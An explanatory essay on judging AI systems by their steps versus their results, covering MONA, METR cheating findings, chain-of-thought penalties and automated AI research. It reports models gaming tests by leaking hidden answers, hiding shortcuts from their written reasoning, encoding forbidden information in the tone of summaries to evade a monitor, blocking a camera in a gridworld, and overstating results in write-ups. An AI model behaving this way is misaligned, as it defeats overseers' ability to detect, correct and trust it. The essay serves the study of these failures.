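Besides looking at a patch's results, Stockfish's developers review its code and limit how often someone may retry an idea. But nobody has to explain why the patched engine's moves are better.

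### The case for process

Ought gives two main reasons for judging steps. First, many important tasks, such as forecasts over decades, government policy and theoretical research, have no result to learn from in time. Second, training on a result rewards whatever produces it, including cheating.

Tests of AI systems already show the second problem. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

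The model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. A model that solves 50 of 100 tasks legitimately and passes another 20 by cheating scores 70% if cheating counts and 50% if it doesn't. To choose between those scores, a tester has to look at how the model got its results, even though every task has a clear pass or fail.

Someone who prefers to judge results can reply that testers should fix each loophole as they find it. Farquhar and colleagues agree that better monitoring is the right response for current systems. They expect monitoring to stop working when systems find ways to cheat that developers can't detect and so can't penalise.

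The case for process also depends on a difficult premise, that people can divide the work into steps and judge each one. Ought's example is a review of the evidence on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The reviewer first makes the question precise, then searches for studies. For each study, the reviewer asks whether the participants resembled that person, whether it was a randomised trial and whether it had serious flaws. The reviewer discards studies that fail any of these checks and summarises the rest. Someone who doesn't know whether iron supplements work can still judge most of these steps.

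The choice of a chess move is much harder to divide up. An engine's search takes millions of small steps, each of which anyone can follow, but the scores at the end come from a neural network that nobody can read. The same problem can arise inside a well-organised piece of work. If an AI system writes "this study has no serious flaws", that sentence comes from a long calculation that the overseer can't see.

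Training on results can also undo a clear division into steps. Suppose a search engine has one component that rates a page's trustworthiness and another that rates its relevance. If the developers adjust both components to increase user satisfaction, the first may start giving high scores to entertaining pages, so that its output no longer measures trustworthiness even though it is still labeled that way. Ought expects most real systems to mix the two approaches, for example by letting user ratings decide only how much weight each component gets.

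### Approval one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, proposed a form of training that keeps later results from influencing what a system learns. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that come after it:

credit for a step = reward now + later rewards

Their method, MONA, replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion, given before anyone sees what the step leads to:

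credit for a step = reward now + overseer's approval

The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training is short-sighted, but the overseer thinks ahead about whether the step looks useful.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote a program and was rewarded when the program passed them. Another model scored whether the tests were correct and valid, but not whether they covered the whole task. Suppose thorough tests and very simple tests both score 0.9, and the program passes 60% of the thorough tests but all of the simple ones. Ordinary training gives the thorough tests credit of 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 and the simple tests 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, so the model learns to write simple tests. MONA gives both 0.9, so the model gains nothing by making its tests easier.

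The results matched this prediction. With ordinary training, the model wrote simple tests and got high scores, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests that it never saw. With MONA, its measured scores were lower, but its programs did better on the separate tests. The researchers used the same rewards in both cases and changed only which steps received credit for them. The setting was rather artificial, because they had told the model at the start to write bad programs so that training had something to improve.

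A second experiment used a small grid in which an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after the first box. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. With MONA and a good overseer, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. When the overseer was less accurate, the agent had to plan several steps ahead to do well, but the researchers could still find a planning distance short enough that it didn't learn to block the camera.

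MONA sacrifices some performance. An engine trained on a grandmaster's approval of each move might come to play better than the grandmaster, because recognising a good move is easier than finding one. But its training would not reward moves like Move 37, which look wrong to the grandmaster but turn out to be right.

The obvious remedy is to let the grandmaster play the position out before giving an opinion. That would work well in chess, where the result of a game is ground truth, but in general it brings the original problem back. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a fixed copy of the model did next, the model in training learned to influence the copy's decision in a way that earned a higher reward.

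MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, a model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the stored answer. Developers therefore have to choose steps short enough to judge reliably. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose failures they considered limited and mostly detectable.

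### Reasoning that misleads the judge

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read it and penalise a model that plans to cheat, but a training mistake at Google shows what can go wrong.

In October 2026 Google described a small training run, unrelated to any model it had released, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, wording about shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

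A developer who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and failed to mention 11 of them. If actual shortcuts increased by the same 26% as the signs of them, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% fall in the wording would therefore exaggerate even the decline in mentioned shortcuts, which was about 10%.

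In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the decline, though two small runs are limited evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can still read the reasoning for signs of cheating, and those signs are more likely to appear if the model hasn't learned to leave them out.

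A third experiment in the MONA study shows that rewarding a model for results can also teach it misleading reasoning. A language model had to decide on loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. It first rewrote each application to leave out nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A monitor read everything the model wrote and penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers invented the applications so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

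With ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet its decisions were better than they could have been without nationality. It had encoded the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. One application came from a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the applicant was Welsh, the model wrote that her debts were low compared with her income. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it wrote that she had very little money to spare. Both summaries mentioned relevant facts and seemed reasonable on their own. The researchers found the problem by changing the nationality on many applications and seeing the decisions change, which is closer to the consistency checks on chess engines than to reading the reasoning.

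In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information, probably because it had been reluctant to mention nationality before training began. The reward for correct decisions was enough to cause this even without the penalty, which seems to have been the main cause in Google's run. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't change the decisions, and the model did about as well as possible without that information.

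These results are evidence against training a model on its written reasoning while also rewarding results that it can improve by cheating. Often the easiest way for the model to satisfy both is to keep cheating and stop writing about it. Under MONA, a step earns no reward from later steps, but it's unclear whether this would have helped in Google's case if the reasoning and the shortcut formed a single step.

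### Research done by AI

Companies that want AI systems to do AI research face a practical choice between judging the research by its results and judging it by its reasoning. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, examined this choice in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. He divides research by how people can check it.

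People can judge some work just by checking whether a number improves, such as a measure of how well a model predicts text. Ordinary science is harder to judge, because someone has to decide whether an experiment was useful and what its results mean. But scientists can test an interpretation with further experiments, and in some fields they can check the mathematics. Carlsmith thinks this explains why scientists have usually agreed on what counts as progress.

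The third kind, which Carlsmith calls conceptual research, has neither experiments nor formal checks to settle an argument. His examples include philosophy, speculation about the distant future and some plans for controlling AI systems that don't exist yet. People think and argue about such work, and often go on disagreeing. He therefore expects it to be the hardest kind to hand over to AI systems safely.

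An experiment by Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), belongs mostly to the first kind. It tested whether AI systems could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The systems had never seen this method, and they could run experiments worth thousands of dollars in computing time.

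The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method raised a score from 40% to 60%, 15% of the gain would be a rise to 43%. The models' write-ups made their results sound better than the measured scores, and a judge who had only the write-ups might have believed them. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but did not fully match it. The test has covered only one human invention so far.

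In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied work that could not be graded with a single number. They gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both of which mean rejection.

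The agents had handled the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computers. Kirgis and colleagues also read the logs and code and found no significant attempt to misrepresent the results. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Their main failures were in judgement. They gave up promising ideas after small, weak experiments and answered criticism by adding caveats instead of changing course.

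In one project, the agent had to find a way to detect when a model for tables of data was receiving unfamiliar data. It tried six signals from inside the model, found no advantage and concluded that such signals didn't help. The expert called this "a huge leap". Even if all six measurements were correct, none of them tested that conclusion, so someone had to judge the agent's reasoning.

An AI reviewer set up to judge the paper had raised the same objection. In fifteen rounds of review, it never recommended accepting either agent's work. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Testing whether this one can recognise good research would require giving it good papers too.

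The human judgements also have limits. The experts knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. There were only two papers, though another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had similar problems. Anonymous reviewers would remove some bias but add noise. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A company could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the accepted ones, much as companies could publish only their best private score on Chatbot Arena.

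Newer models may do better. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that these abilities were also getting harder to measure. The same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first and using it to improve the methods for judging conceptual research. AI researchers could, for instance, run large numbers of tests of debate and similar methods that help weaker judges. They could also study how a model behaves where people can check its work, to learn how far to trust it elsewhere. Studying the model in this way is a different kind of process-based evaluation, because it examines the system that produced an argument as well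 as the argument's steps.

Carlsmith acknowledges a gap in the plan. An aid that helps judges with physics questions may not help with philosophy, which has few agreed answers to test it on. The evidence would also be misleading if a model deliberately behaved well only where people could check it. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, even ordinary experimental research depended on judgements that the experiments didn't settle, which suggests a further difficulty.

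### Results that come too late

Some work has a clear result, but it comes too late to help improve the system. Suppose a developer asks an AI system thousands of questions about what the world will be like in 30 years. The developer can check the forecasts then, but nobody will still be using that system. Stockfish's developers can try a change, see the result within days and try another, while this developer has to wait 30 years for one round of testing.

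The developer could test the system on questions about next month instead. That would expose a bad forecaster quickly, but short-range and long-range forecasting may require different skills. A system could do well on monthly questions by assuming that little will change, which would fail over three decades. Questions about the past have known answers, but the system may have memorized them from its training data. The remaining option is to examine how the system reaches a long-range forecast, for example whether it uses relevant history and considers what could prove the forecast wrong.

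Ought compares this with the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers couldn't launch it a thousand times and keep the design that worked most often, so they relied on understanding its parts and the plan for unfolding it in space. Much of that understanding presumably came from results, since engineers can test a motor or hinge many times on the ground. They needed reasoning mainly for how the parts would work together. A forecast of the next 30 years has fewer parts that anyone can test separately.

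### Results nobody can afford

With a rare disaster, waiting for the result defeats the purpose of the test. Suppose an AI system controls equipment at a chemical plant, and the operators will accept at most one catastrophic failure in a million decisions. If the chance of failure is p for each decision, and decisions are independent, then

probability of no failure in n decisions = (1 − p)^n

A system that fails on average once in a million decisions has a 37% chance of making a million decisions without a failure. The operators would need to see about three million decisions without a failure before that chance fell to 5%. At its peak, Fishtest could have played three million chess games in about two hours, but a plant can't test a system on millions of decisions that might poison its neighbours.

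A simulator could, but only with the situations its designers thought to include. KataGo misjudged rings of stones even after playing an enormous number of games. If a simulator's valves never stick, three million safe decisions in it would reveal nothing about a fault that appears only when two valves stick at once.

Farquhar and colleagues think step-by-step approval may be worth some lost performance in cases like this, where even a low rate of hidden failures is unacceptable and no monitor can be trusted to catch them all. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the most resistant bacteria alive. At the plant, training would reward a proposed change if an engineer could see why it was safe and useful, and would give no extra reward for later output. Each step would have to be too small to cause a disaster alone. The plant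 would probably produce less than if its system had learned from output alone, and its safety would still depend on the engineer's ability to recognise a dangerous change.
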